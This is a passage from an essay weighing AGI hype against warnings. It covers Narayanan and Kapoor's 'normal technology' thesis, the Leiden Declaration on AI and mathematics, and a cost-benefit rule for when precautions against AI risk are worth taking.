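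METR's November findings from inside Anthropic have since weakened one step in this argument, because handing work to AI seems to have sped up progress there, at least on well-scoped tasks. Narayanan can still reply that those are the tasks he expected AI to take over. He could also reply that individual researchers have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

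A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The post argues that this is the wrong question, because AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. It also predicts that Narayanan and Kapoor will be proved wrong about forecasting and persuasion, two skills in which they doubted that AI would do much better than trained people. Watters (2026), a long-standing critic of technology in schools, objects from the opposite direction. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* rejects the word "normal" altogether and treats the label as rhetoric.

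Narayanan and Kapoor describe a mechanism, make predictions that could fail and name the development that would overturn their view, recursive self-improvement. Their work is informed speculation by the same standard as the AI Futures Project's, though the two reach nearly opposite conclusions. However, they don't say how likely that development is. Narayanan said in July that he was "not particularly losing sleep" over it, which could mean a 2% chance or a 20% chance. The AI Futures Project thinks the loop of AI improving AI will probably close during 2027 if nobody slows it down. The two groups disagree mostly about how likely this is and whether slow adoption and other outside bottlenecks would still hold AI back afterwards.

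### What the mathematicians signed

On 2 June 2026, a group of sixteen mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The headline of The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) uses three words from the declaration. Futurism called the declaration perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet and said it was "throwing cold water" on claims of a revolution in mathematics.

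The original is less dismissive. It opens by saying that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. "Don't believe the hype" is the heading of one short recommendation to policymakers. The recommendation says that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, but not that AI is bad at mathematics. It advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting.

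Most of the text is about protecting mathematics as a discipline. The signatories worry about plausible but faulty proofs, missing credit for the people whose work the models draw on, and companies that announce results in blog posts before anyone can examine them. They also object to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure a product's general reasoning. They think developers are interested in mathematics largely because proofs can be checked automatically, the same advantage that Kahn saw in coding. This is a good reason not to assume that a model that can prove a famous theorem can also run a hospital.

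The declaration never mentions AGI, but Jim Portegies, who convened the group, connected it to AGI in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, a university news story. He said companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything, and that AGI is just around the corner. He called this exaggerated and added that models had much more trouble with other tasks, such as developing new theories.

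By September, mathematicians sounded more worried. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that 25 Fields medallists complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The letter to the Royal Society followed within days. These statements came from different groups, so they don't show that individual mathematicians changed their minds. But a minister who took the Leiden advice in June and consulted mathematicians again in September would have heard much more about how fast AI was moving. The two warnings are compatible, since companies can exaggerate a technology that is also improving alarmingly fast.

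### The cost of each mistake

People can lose by believing an inflated claim or by dismissing a sound warning, and there are documented cases of both.

AI Now's example of the first is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration started in the 1980s because of military ambitions for AI and fear of Japanese competition. It spent about a billion dollars of public money and missed its goals. AI Now says everyone now acknowledges it as a failure. That is a little too strong, because some of the money paid for useful work on parallel computers.

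Hype may also lead companies to cut jobs, though the reasons they give for layoffs are not always the real ones. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it was cutting 4,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. If they are right, those workers did not lose their jobs because their employer believed the hype. The executives who told Harvard Business Review that they had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do are better evidence that such beliefs lead to layoffs.

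Narayanan says that someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years may decide to make money quickly and stop learning. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, that person will have wasted what Narayanan considers perhaps the best time in history to build skills. The opposite mistake, spending years on a skill that a machine then makes worthless, is just as easy to imagine, and nobody has good figures for either mistake.

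Tobacco is the classic case of a dismissed warning. By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette companies spent decades encouraging doubt about the evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions this history to show that corporations can profit from uncertainty. It is also a warning to sceptics, because the people calling for more proof were wrong, and smoking killed millions while the argument went on. The case that AI is dangerous is not as well documented so far. The comparison is also imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while some AI companies say openly that theirs could be.

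False alarms seem to be rarer than people think, at least in public health and the environment. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of regulators responding to a danger that wasn't real, and judged only four to be false alarms. One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and harmed some of them. The figure can't be applied directly to AGI, because the sample covered only warnings that governments had found convincing enough to act on, and not failed predictions that everyone ignored.

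A precaution is worth taking, on average, when the probability that the warning behind it is true is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that making AI companies report accidents costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the warning is right. That is worth doing if the chance is above 1%. A year's halt to AI development that cost $200 billion and would prevent $2 trillion of damage needs a chance above 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% should support the reporting rule and oppose the halt, without having to decide whether the warning is foresight or hype.

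The calculation also explains how people with very different expectations can agree on a policy. Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near but wants regulators to watch for fully automated AI research. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think such automation could be close and also want governments involved.
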